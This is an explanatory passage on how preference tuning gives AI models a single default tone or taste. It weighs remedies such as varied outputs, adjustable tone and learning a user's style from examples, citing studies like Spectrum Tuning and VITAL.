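Such data would not solve the problem of averaging, because preference tuning could still impose a local majority's taste on everyone in the country. The model would then still have a single default, though a local one instead of an American one or a service persona.

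Training models to vary their outputs avoids this, and it suits images particularly well. An image tool could offer four portraits with different expressions and let the user pick. Ordinary tuned language models are bad at this kind of variety. *Spectrum Tuning* gave models tasks with many valid answers and sampled each task 100 times. Ordinary tuned Gemma produced about six different valid answers per task on average, while the spectrum-tuned version produced about 40.

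That variety came with lower chat quality. On AlpacaEval, which tests chat quality, spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 6 and the ordinary tuned version scored 54. The researchers didn't optimize their models for chat and suggest that variety and chat quality might be combined, but they also say the two may be fundamentally in tension. Raising the temperature is an easier way to get variety, but Zhang and colleagues found that it didn't reliably broaden the range of values in models' replies.

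Varied expressions can also be wrong for the request, because they have to fit the occasion as well as the country. *Back to the Communities* describes how Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers because the system enforced diversity regardless of context. Similarly, an image model that assigned expressions at random might give a mourner at a funeral a broad smile.

Adjustable tone is the easiest remedy to offer. It may not need special training, since users can describe the tone they want. In tests on health questions, *VITAL* (2025) found that plain prompting gave more pluralistic answers than a more complex system designed for the purpose. Those questions were about values and opinions, so the result may not apply to tone. An adjustable tone setting also helps only users who know what to change.

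A better control might use examples instead of a scale. A user could give the model five of her emails, and it could infer how she apologizes and how much enthusiasm she shows. The model would have to learn a person's habits from a few examples, and ordinary tuning often makes models worse at this. *Spectrum Tuning* compared tuned and untuned models on tasks such as predicting a person's next answer from earlier ones. Tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven.

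The best remedy depends on the product. For portraits, varied outputs seem best, because users can compare faces at a glance and nobody has to guess the users' nationality. For a letter to someone else, a short question about the recipient is probably worth the interruption. Everyday chat happens too often for questions, so it depends most on a good default. Local data are the most promising way to find one, and settings can serve people it doesn't suit.
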